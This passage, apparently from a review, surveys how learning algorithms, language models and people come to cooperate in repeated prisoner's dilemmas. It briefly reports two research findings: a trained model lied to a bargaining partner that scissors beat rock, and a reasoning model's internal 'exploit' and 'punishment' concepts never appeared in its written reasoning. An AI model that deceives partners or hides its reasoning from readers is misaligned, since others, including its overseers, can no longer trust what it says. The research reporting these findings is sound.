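1. **Adapting within a game.** They trained a network only against random memory-one players. When it then met particular fixed strategies, it moved to the best reply within the game.
2. **Becoming open to extortion.** They froze that network's weights and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, since a player that adapts to whatever pays best can be led to cooperate on unfair terms.
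3. **Extorting each other.** They took two networks that had learned extortion and trained them together. Within each game, each network's pressure led the other to cooperate more. The weight updates then reinforced this change, and the pair ended up cooperating.

Mixed training combines these steps in a single run. Playing against random players keeps the networks adaptable, and other learners can then shape their behavior. Partway through training, networks of both types tried to extort their partner at the start of a game, then cooperated more if the partner was another learner. They mostly defected against memory-one players that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

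Either of two changes to the training made cooperation collapse into mutual defection, for both methods. In one, the networks trained only against another learner, with no random memory-one players, so training did not reward adapting to different partners. In the other, the random players remained, but the network was told at the start of each game whether its partner was a learner and, if not, the partner's probabilities of cooperating. It could then choose a good reply to a memory-one player immediately and use a separate, unresponsive policy against other learners. The learner therefore needs both varied partners and to have to work out from play who its partner is.

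The evidence for the intermediate steps is weaker for A2C. Pairs of A2C extorters at first became more cooperative, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The A2C network also earned about 1.25 a round against its frozen partner, compared with about 0.9 for the network trained by the other method, but its irregular play looked more like exploitation of that partner's particular weaknesses than ordinary extortion. Full mixed training led to cooperation with both methods, so these problems mainly affect the explanation of why cooperation emerged.

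The fixed length of 100 rounds is also a theoretical problem, because perfectly rational players who know which round is last should defect throughout. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as an approximation to an open-ended game and argue that it is long enough for networks this small. A more capable learner might detect the approaching end and start defecting in the last rounds, then in progressively earlier ones.

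Errors may also threaten cooperation between partners that both adapt. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studied players that infer each other's intentions when moves are sometimes carried out wrongly. If one player mistakes an accident for hostility and retaliates, the other correctly sees a deliberate attack and retaliates too, and cooperation can break down permanently. The damage is temporary against a tit-for-tat program, because the program has no beliefs about its partner to revise. The networks of Weis and colleagues did not face such errors.

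### Randomising how much players care about each other

Baker, at OpenAI, produced varied partners by letting each player's reward include a random share of its partner's payoff in each training game. The player saw only a noisy estimate of how much weight each of them put on the other's payoff, and the amount of noise differed between the two. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, so cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 2 and raised its partner's by 4. If a player puts weight w on its partner's payoff and 1 − w on its own, cooperating changes its reward by 4w − 2(1 − w), which is positive when w is above 1/3. Some partners therefore had good reason to cooperate whatever happened and others had reason to defect, so a player had to judge from its partner's moves which kind it had met.

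After training, Baker tested the players in the ordinary game, with no shared reward and no uncertainty. Players trained only on their own payoffs defected. Those trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves. They also defected more often against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their cooperation was conditional.

As in the work of Weis and colleagues, the players had to be unsure about their partners. When both saw the same noisy information, they learned to defect. When their estimates differed but were equally noisy, they cooperated but often let a persistent defector exploit them. Replacing a player with a randomly chosen earlier version of itself 10% of the time also helped, and made the partners even more varied.

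This method does not meet the strict condition for discovering reciprocity without being told, because the training reward included the other player's payoff. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), players still gave weight to each other's payoffs during the test, and mutual cooperation rose from rare to more than 80% of rounds as that weight approached one half. Cooperation of that kind could come entirely from the altered reward.

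Baker's result is harder to dismiss because shared reward gives a player a reason to cooperate, but no reason to withhold cooperation from defectors in particular. When players shared rewards equally and knew it for certain, they never learned to reciprocate. The designer gave players a motive to cooperate during training, but they learned on their own to make their cooperation conditional, and continued to do so when rewards were no longer shared. Weis and colleagues provide a stronger case of discovery because they chose the mixture of partners but trained each network only on its own, unaltered payoff.

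## Language models in repeated games

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and its training text almost certainly includes descriptions of tit-for-tat. A model that reciprocates may be repeating what it has read. It could also work out from the rules that reciprocating increases its payoff, or learn this from the payoffs it receives, during a game or through further training. These processes can all produce the same moves, so to distinguish recall from reasoning, researchers have to change the game in ways that affect the two differently.

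High scores in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma don't show whether language models have discovered reciprocal cooperation, because a model that had memorised the literature on the game might do equally well. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models did particularly well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. They did worse at Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. In a tournament reported in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies.

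### Disguising the game

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the game without its familiar vocabulary, as an interaction with another agent over several rounds, with two options called L and R and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked each model 50 times for its opening move, and 50 times for its next move after each possible outcome of the previous round. Together, the answers make up a memory-one strategy for each model.

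All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. After cooperating with a defector, every model except Llama always defected.

| Model | Closest known strategy | Main departure from it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperated only 42% of the time after mutual defection |
| GPT-4o | Grim trigger | None |
| GPT-5 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver | Cooperated 54% of the time after defecting on a cooperator |
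| Llama 3.3 70B | Generous tit-for-tat | Cooperated 56% of the time after mutual defection |

Forgiver defects only if, in the previous round, it cooperated and its opponent defected. None of the models played plain tit-for-tat, but the strategies they came close to all have names in the literature. A model could also recognize the game from its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The neutral labels therefore rule out only recall that depends on words like "cooperate".

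The models could not learn from payoffs here, because each question was separate and described at most one past round. Their reciprocity must have come from earlier training or from reasoning about the rules.

A harder test is to change the game so that a memorised strategy no longer works. Pal and colleagues told the models that the game would end after each round with probability w, set at 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1 − w. Claude played Forgiver at every value, which left it open to exploitation at w = 0.5. A permanent defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on against Forgiver, which at that value is worth 7.3 in total, while cooperating is worth 6.

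Llama played grim trigger at all four values, although it had been more forgiving when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds". Grim trigger is an equilibrium at all four, so this was a sound strategy, but Llama did not adjust it to the length of the game. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the expected game became shorter, but neither reached an equilibrium.

Pal and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that a player who cooperated lost x points and gave the other player 10. In a very long game, win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver can sustain cooperation only if x is at most 5, because they punish for a single round. Grim trigger can sustain it at higher values of x. GPT-4o switched from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger as x rose, which is consistent with the theory. GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards permanent defection, while Claude kept playing Forgiver up to x = 9.

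Much less published work examines strategies that remember two rounds. When the prompt described the last two rounds, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that could sustain cooperation in a very long game. But a model can pass this test by ignoring the older round and applying a good memory-one strategy.

When the prompt included the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost all the time, while GPT-5 and Llama kept conditional strategies. The original prompt had already defined the reward as the player's total points, so this sentence did not change the game. If the first three models had been cooperating because they had worked out that it earned more points, they would have had no reason to stop. Their cooperation looks more like a default that a competitive instruction overrides.

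Pal and colleagues then ran tournaments between the five models' strategies under 15 sets of conditions, and Claude's strategy won 12 of them. It did well because the other entrants also tended to cooperate.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) also varied the chance of the game ending so that memorised play would not be enough. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were highly competitive in their tournaments. Google's models were more aggressive and OpenAI's were more cooperative.

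Models seem to distinguish repeated games from one-round games. In the *CoopEval* benchmark, recent models consistently defected in one-round dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned before answering.

### Cooperation across 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The prompts used random pairs of letters as labels and gave the number of rounds and the full history. Ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, measured cooperation.

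Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that test strategic depth, such as guessing two thirds of the average guess. Scores in those games ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 11% of the mean. A model's skill at anticipating other players' reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will cooperate.

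Differences in training text are also an unlikely explanation. Later models were presumably trained on at least as much text about tit-for-tat as earlier ones, yet cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso suggests that the cause is the further training developers use to shape a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text, but the experiment could not isolate the effect of that training.

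Affonso measured reciprocity by calculating how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected, and sorted the models into four types.

| Type | Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
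| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first two types clearly reciprocate, but the line between them is doubtful. Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger because they almost never cooperate after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does so either. The two strategies differ in how they respond when a partner defects and later cooperates again, and these percentages don't isolate that case. GPT-4.1 also forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet it counts as a strict reciprocator.

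The prisoner's dilemma games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting works well against tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting. GPT-5 Nano defected almost from the start, so it would earn close to 14.

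Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, whereas people typically do so in 10% to 20%. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not reason backwards from the last round. Its cooperation rate had fallen from nearly 100% in the first round, but some of its opponents were fixed strategies that defect, and it rarely cooperated after a defection. Much of the decline could therefore be retaliation rather than a response to the approaching end of the game.

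Pal and colleagues had five models play ten-round games against one another. When the models knew the length of the game, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The other four cooperated to the end.

Affonso's overall cooperation rates are not fully comparable across models, because the models faced different partners. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another as well as fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, with one trial each. This problem affects the reciprocity figures less, because they take the partner's previous move into account.

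The two studies got different results for Llama 3.3 70B, which was close to generous tit-for-tat in one and cooperated more after defection in the other. Affonso showed the whole history in the prompts, announced the last round, shuffled the action labels and pooled results from ten games. Pal and colleagues described one past round and always used L for cooperation, so a preference for L could have made a model look more cooperative. Reciprocity in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable strategy.

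Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for a related trait, consideration for other models' welfare. Opus 4.8 showed the most. For example, it was the most likely to support another model that expressed distress. Such consideration could lead a model to cooperate whatever its partner does, so these tests do not measure reciprocity.

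### Models that write whole strategies

A model can also write a complete strategy in advance for a program to play. Willis and colleagues (2025) developed this approach with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated it with four newer models. For each type of prompt, a model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and a model from the same developer turned them into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

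The strategies written to be cooperative were mostly conditional. When the prompt described the game openly, they cooperated with one another at least 99% of the time. Against aggressive strategies, they cooperated 3% of the time if GPT-5.4 Mini had written them, 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The neutral strategies behaved similarly, so the models wrote reciprocal strategies even without being told to be cooperative.

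Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 players, four with each attitude. In every match, each player used a strategy picked at random from its attitude's set. Attitudes with higher payoffs spread until one took over the population. If all three did equally well, the aggressive attitude would win a third of the time. It won the following shares of 500 simulations.

| Model | Open description | Disguised | Open, after revision | Open, with errors |
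|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% | 14% |

The disguised prompt described the game as a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation, without the language of game theory. Aggressive strategies then won more often for all four models, though still less than a third of the time. This would make sense if the models draw partly on published strategies when they recognise the game, but can also write workable reciprocal strategies when they don't. Alternatively, the practical setting itself may lead to tougher bargaining.

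Aggressive strategies also won more often when the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, because the aggressive ones improved relative to the cooperative ones. Errors that flipped 10% of moves also helped aggressive strategies. With these errors, when eight of the 12 players started aggressive, aggressive strategies won 52% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and prompt.

The earlier study found a similar advantage for cooperation. With the open description, aggression won 4% of simulations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14% for ChatGPT-4o. However, Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues later simulated populations of hundreds of players whose strategies spread by cultural evolution and found that newer models produced worse outcomes.

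These simulations only select among strategies that the models have already written, so the experiment tests what models can produce from their knowledge and reasoning and doesn't show that they learn from payoffs. Each result also depends on a single set of 75 strategies. Running more simulations makes the winning shares more precise for that set, but a second set from the same model could give different shares.

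### How reasoning changes a model's move

Another way to check whether a model recognizes that reciprocity pays is to read its written reasoning. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before each move. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies. The prompt used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" but named neither the game nor the opponent's strategy. It included up to ten past rounds and stated a 70% chance of another round.

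With that chance of another round, cooperating is narrowly the best reply to tit-for-tat. It earns an average total of 10 points, compared with 9.8 for alternating between defection and cooperation and 7.3 for always defecting.

The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about its own next move. They read the probability of each answer directly from the network. The probabilities of defecting before any reasoning and after all of it were as follows.

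| Opponent | Best move | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 27% | 83% |
| Random | Defect | 32% | 87% |
| Always defect | Defect | 34% | 94% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 29% | 65% |

Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation about equally against every opponent. Reasoning pushed it towards defection against all four, which made its choices worse against tit-for-tat and better against the other three. It defected somewhat less against tit-for-tat than against the others, but there is little sign that it had worked out the value of reciprocity.

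In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model misidentified tit-for-tat, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning and then switched to a wrong answer. After several rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat's recent moves were the same as a permanent defector's. The model could have given up one point to cooperate once and see whether its opponent cooperated in the next round, as tit-for-tat would have. Instead, it became more confident in the wrong answer, and its probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

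When the model did identify tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate. Its estimate of the opponent generally changed before its choice of move did, which suggests that the reasoning influenced the decision and wasn't just a justification written afterwards.

The model's written reasoning was incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which translates the model's intermediate activity into words it is disposed to produce. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" and related words appeared in this readout 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote any of them. In about 71% of rounds, words about punishment appeared in the readout but never in the text.

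Words about punishment were most common in the model's internal activity against the random player, which doesn't retaliate. They were less common against tit-for-tat, and least common against opponents that always cooperated or always defected. The model may therefore treat any variation in an opponent's moves as possible punishment, rather than tracking actual retaliation. The researchers did not alter this internal activity to see whether the model's moves would change, so its effect on those moves is uncertain.

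### Training models on their own payoffs

Piche and colleagues tested whether a language model's initial inclination to cooperate survives further training. They used small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and each model played against a copy of itself. They trained the models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that makes moves more likely if they lead to higher payoffs than those in comparable games. Each player was rewarded only for its own payoff.

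The first game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its name did not appear in the prompt, and its moves were called A and B. The other two were bargaining games.

- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, both players can see all the values, and each submits a claim without discussion.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more. The players exchange messages before submitting their claims, and then see each other's hands.

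If the players together claim more than is available, they receive shares in proportion to their claims. Suppose both players in Trust-and-Split claim all ten coins. Each gets five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less claims none, the other gets 100 and the average is 50. Since the roles change from round to round, both players gain in the long run if each claims none when the coins are worth less to them.

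In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's average payoff started above that of mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

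All the games lasted ten rounds, but a known ending is unlikely to explain the defection, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained the models on games of random length. The models defected as small networks do when they start with no knowledge of the game, even though the models' earlier training had included text about reciprocity.

The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the policy-gradient update. In the prisoner's dilemma, three runs averaged a payoff of 2.96 per round, close to the 3 for mutual cooperation. When they removed only that term, the average was 1. The trained model cooperated with opponents that cooperated. Against an opponent that always defected, it lost only the first round, then defected too.

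The table of results for Trust-and-Split shows how selective the cooperation was. "Greedy" models were trained in the ordinary way on their own payoffs, and "cooperative" models were trained on the sum of both players' payoffs.

| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
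| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation but lost far less to greedy partners. It also took somewhat more than its share from the cooperative models, as a self-interested player would if its partner never retaliated.

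Piche and colleagues also checked whether another learner could profit by deviating. They froze one model and trained a new one against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the new model learned to cheat, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. The larger model accepted this. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment model, the new model found no way to profit by cheating and learned to cooperate.

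The method did not always work. In each bargaining game, two of the eight runs ended in persistent greed. When the researchers used the same settings with another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs failed and produced malformed text.

Training also uses information that an independent learner would not have. The added term requires the other player's advantages, which the method calculates from that player's rewards. After training, the model plays without seeing them. Although the model's reward never includes the other player's payoff, the model does not discover reciprocity from its own payoffs alone.

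Recalling tit-for-tat from text was not enough to produce these results. When Piche and colleagues prompted the model to play tit-for-tat without further training, it largely did so in the prisoner's dilemma. It did not cooperate robustly in the bargaining games, even though the prompts spelled out what counted as cooperating and defecting in each. Pretraining on text may still have made the later training easier, but it isn't essential, since Duque and colleagues had obtained play close to tit-for-tat from small networks without it.

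## What success and failure show about AI capability

Q-learners, gradient learners and language models trained on their own payoffs have all ended up defecting in every round. With the usual payoffs, this earns each player 1 a round instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated. This can look like a basic lack of intelligence, because the algorithms still defect after many thousands of rounds, while anyone who reads the payoff table soon sees that cooperation is better for both players.

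The argument assumes that people find cooperation easy and that the algorithm faces the same problem as a person looking at the payoff table. Economists who doubt that pricing algorithms will learn to collude have mostly assumed instead that cooperation is hard for anyone. Schwalbe (2019), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, argued that tacit collusion is slower and harder than legal scholars had supposed, partly because people in laboratory markets with more than two firms need to exchange information to collude. Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis had argued in 2018 that algorithms would struggle to solve such coordination problems without communicating. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, added that economists regularly overestimate how far recent progress in machine learning applies to such a complex coordination problem.

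These sceptics expect algorithms to fail, but they attribute the failure to the task rather than to the algorithms. Experiments with people help to decide between the two explanations. If people fail at the same task, the algorithms' failure is weak evidence that algorithms lack something people have.

### How people play

In 1978 Roth and Murnighan had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. 19% of them opened by cooperating when the chance of another round was 10.5%, and only 36% did when it was 89.5%. Each person played one game per condition, so the experiment came close to testing what people infer from a payoff table before they have much experience.

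Later experiments let people play many repeated games, usually with a different partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They used the data to estimate how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game equivalent to one with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

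| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In the first game, people cooperate almost as often when the game is about to end as when it will probably go on. Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium in the top row, so much of this early cooperation must happen for reasons other than people understanding that it pays. People learn to distinguish the two situations over several games.

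Many people never learn to cooperate, even when cooperation could benefit them. When cooperation could be an equilibrium, 51% of people opened the first game by cooperating, and 53% did so in the fifteenth. With a 90% chance of another round, the share who opened the seventh game by cooperating ranged from 30% to 87%, depending on the payoffs.

The main obstacle seems to be uncertainty about the partner. Suppose a player thinks the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, cooperating is better if p is above about 6%, which is also the threshold above which tit-for-tat can spread among defectors. The threshold rises to 20% at δ = 0.75 and 50% at δ = 0.6, and at δ = 0.5 no belief about the partner makes cooperating better.

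Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation rates only in games where this threshold was low. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but the threshold was above 50%, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. The threshold depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, even though S doesn't affect whether grim trigger is an equilibrium. If S were −7 instead of 0, the threshold at δ = 0.9 would rise from 6% to one third. A player can therefore understand that mutual cooperation gives both players more than mutual defection and still have good reason to defect.

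People also adjust to the partners they meet. Participants whose previous partner had cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, although the new partner was usually someone else. A game that lasted 15 rounds instead of five raised cooperation in the next game by six percentage points.

Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most of what people do. In one experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants to specify their strategies in advance. With a strong temptation to defect and a 50% chance of another round, 53% chose always defect and 5% chose tit-for-tat. When the chance of another round was 90%, the shares were 14% and 39%. When Q-learners with one round of memory cooperate, they most often use win-stay, lose-shift, which was never common among people. People do reach tit-for-tat, but they start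 with a lifetime of experience dealing with others, so they do not discover it from payoffs alone.

The evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate is mixed. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which Proto and colleagues divided participants into two groups by IQ score. When the chance of another round was high, the two groups behaved alike in the first game, but the higher-scoring group then learned to cooperate more than the other. No such difference appeared when the chance was lower. Across the literature they surveyed, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and intelligence, economic training or altruism.

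### When people know the partner's strategy

Uncertainty about the partner can't explain every human failure. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer program and told them it used grim trigger. The participants didn't have to guess what their partner would do, and had no reason to care about its welfare. The best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate in every round if the chance of another round is high enough, and otherwise to defect in every round.

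Only 1% to 3% of the participants behaved exactly as the theory predicts across all their games. A single slip was enough to fail that standard, but only 3% to 8% met the looser one of behaving as predicted at least 95% of the time.

A 2021 draft of *Facing the Grim Truth* distinguished two kinds of error. Some people defected after a run of cooperation, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon. Others defected and later went back to cooperating, which achieves nothing against a program that never cooperates again after a defection. People who scored higher on a measure of cognition made this second error less often, so some of the failures reflect limited ability.

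### What a simple learner has to work with

The argument from obviousness also assumes that the algorithm has the same information as a person. In *Algorithmic Pricing*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019) explain that the programmer decides which variables the algorithm's strategy may depend on, how often it experiments and how much weight it gives to recent experience. The algorithm has to learn everything else from its payoffs, without being given the payoff table or told that there is another player.

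A person in the learning algorithm's position would face two unmarked buttons and a lamp with four colours. After each press, a number would appear and the lamp might change colour. The person wouldn't know that the colours record someone else's choices, or that this other person is also pressing buttons to see what happens. Many people would probably settle on the button that gives the higher number right away. The algorithm spends many of its thousands of rounds learning by trial what a person could quickly read from the payoff table.

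This reply applies to tabular Q-learners and to gradient learners that start with no information about the game, but not to language models, which can read the rules.

Even a learner that knew the whole payoff table would control only its own moves. If its partner defects whatever happens, defecting is the best reply. Two independent learners can both be making their best reply and still earn a third of what they would by cooperating, because neither gains by responding to the other's moves until the other does the same. Calvano and colleagues point out that algorithms have to coordinate on both a cooperative outcome and a way of punishing deviations from it, while each one's experiments may disrupt what the other is learning.

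People also learn to defect when defection is the right answer. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation fell to low levels as participants gained experience in games where it couldn't be an equilibrium. This decline doesn't suggest that the participants lacked intelligence.

### Where people and Q-learners cooperate

If Q-learners defected because they were too simple, people should cooperate in many games where Q-learners do not. Schaefer compared simulated Q-learners with human data from Dal Bó and Fréchette's collection. The simulations covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with 100 games of a million rounds for each. The human data covered 24 combinations of payoffs and discount factors, and cooperation could be an equilibrium in all of them. Schaefer matched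 each of the 24 with the 100 simulated settings most like it on two measures of how strongly the game favours cooperation, then averaged the results of those settings.

The cooperation rates of people and Q-learners have a correlation of more than 0.8, which suggests that both largely fail in the same games. Both cooperate less as the loss from cooperating with a defector grows, so much of the difficulty comes from the game itself. Learners with optimistic starting values matched the human results better than those with pessimistic ones, though the correlation was high for both.

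The comparison doesn't show that Q-learners are as capable as people. Schaefer measured human cooperation by the opening move in the seventh game, after six mostly short games, whereas the learners had a million rounds. The strategies differed too. The cooperative pairs of learners mostly used "always cooperate", "win-stay lose-shift", or the rule that alternates between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Grim trigger is one of people's favourite strategies, but Schaefer counted pairs that used it as uncooperative because they never recover from a defection.

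### Whether success shows intelligence

The opposite inference is that a learner must be intelligent if it discovers reciprocity from its own payoffs. Dharna and colleagues argue more generally that reward-driven algorithms can invent new knowledge. Their examples include AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own.

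Skill at competitive games such as Go is weak evidence of skill at establishing cooperation. An opponent that exploits every weakness forces a learner to improve at Go, because one player's gain is the other's loss, but teaches it to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, found direct evidence of this gap. They compared 25 algorithms across a wide range of two-player games in which each player has two moves, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and ranked each algorithm on six measures, including its average payoff and its worst result against any partner. Algorithms based on regret minimisation, a method central to champion poker programs, ranked between 17th and 19th on average. Versions of tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set of games.

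An algorithm called S++ had the best average rank, 1.2. It has a set of ready-made strategies, which Crandall and colleagues call experts, and an aspiration level, which is its estimate of the achievable payoff per round. It repeatedly picks an expert that could reach this level, follows it for several rounds, and then adjusts the level towards what it earned. Against a copy of itself in Chicken, it first used strategies meant to exploit its partner, then switched to fair cooperation when these failed.

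S++ was much less successful with people. In four repeated games, it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues then developed S#, a version that could send and respond to simple messages, such as proposals and threats. In their final study, 66 participants played three games, including a prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was human. Being able to exchange messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#, so the same kinds of player can succeed or fail depending on whether they can communicate.

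Pairs of S# algorithms did better still. People often defected after cooperation had begun, which usually lowered their scores, and many broke their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much as S# pairs if they had been as loyal and honest as S#. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020) reports that without messages, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people, although it does much better with machines like itself.

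S# shows that machines can sustain cooperation with people, but it doesn't discover reciprocity from its own payoffs. Before play begins, it computes its experts from a description of the game, and some of them are trigger strategies that punish a partner for leaving a proposed arrangement. The algorithm learns when to use retaliation, an idea its designers supplied.

People have also cooperated with a language model they could chat with. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 and chatted with it, either before every round or only before the first round of each game. Cooperation was high, and at first it was comparable to that between people in an earlier experiment. Because everyone could chat with the model, the result doesn't show how much the chat contributed.

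Very simple learners can also succeed, such as the self-play Q-learners that store a table of eight numbers and the memoryless learners that store only two. The memoryless learners stop cooperating if they update both estimates after every round, so for them better learning leads to less cooperation.

Language models with greater general ability do not reliably cooperate more. In Affonso's tests, the models differed far more in how often they cooperated than in their scores in games of strategic depth.

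### Ability, disposition and joint dynamics

A cooperation rate can reflect a player's ability to work out a good strategy, its disposition to use that strategy, or the way two players change each other as they adapt. Researchers have to hold two of these steady to learn much about the third.

Pairing a learner with a partner whose strategy is fixed gives the cleanest test of ability, because the problem then has one answer that doesn't change. Duffy and colleagues tested people this way. Sandholm and Crites paired Q-learners with a tit-for-tat program, and all of the learners found the best reply. The test should include games in which the right answer is to defect, since otherwise a player that always cooperates would pass without understanding anything.

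Tests of small learners can't settle what language models can do. A Q-learner's failure in 1996 is no evidence about a frontier model of late 2026, which can read the rules and calculate the best reply before its first move. Even the result from the 14-billion-parameter model whose reasoning led it to defect against tit-for-tat is little evidence about much larger and newer models.

An experimenter can separate disposition from ability by keeping the game the same and changing something that shouldn't affect the best strategy. Pal and colleagues did this by telling models to maximise their own points, which was already the stated goal. Three of the five models then defected almost all the time, although they had just produced reciprocal strategies, so disposition explains the change better than a loss of ability.

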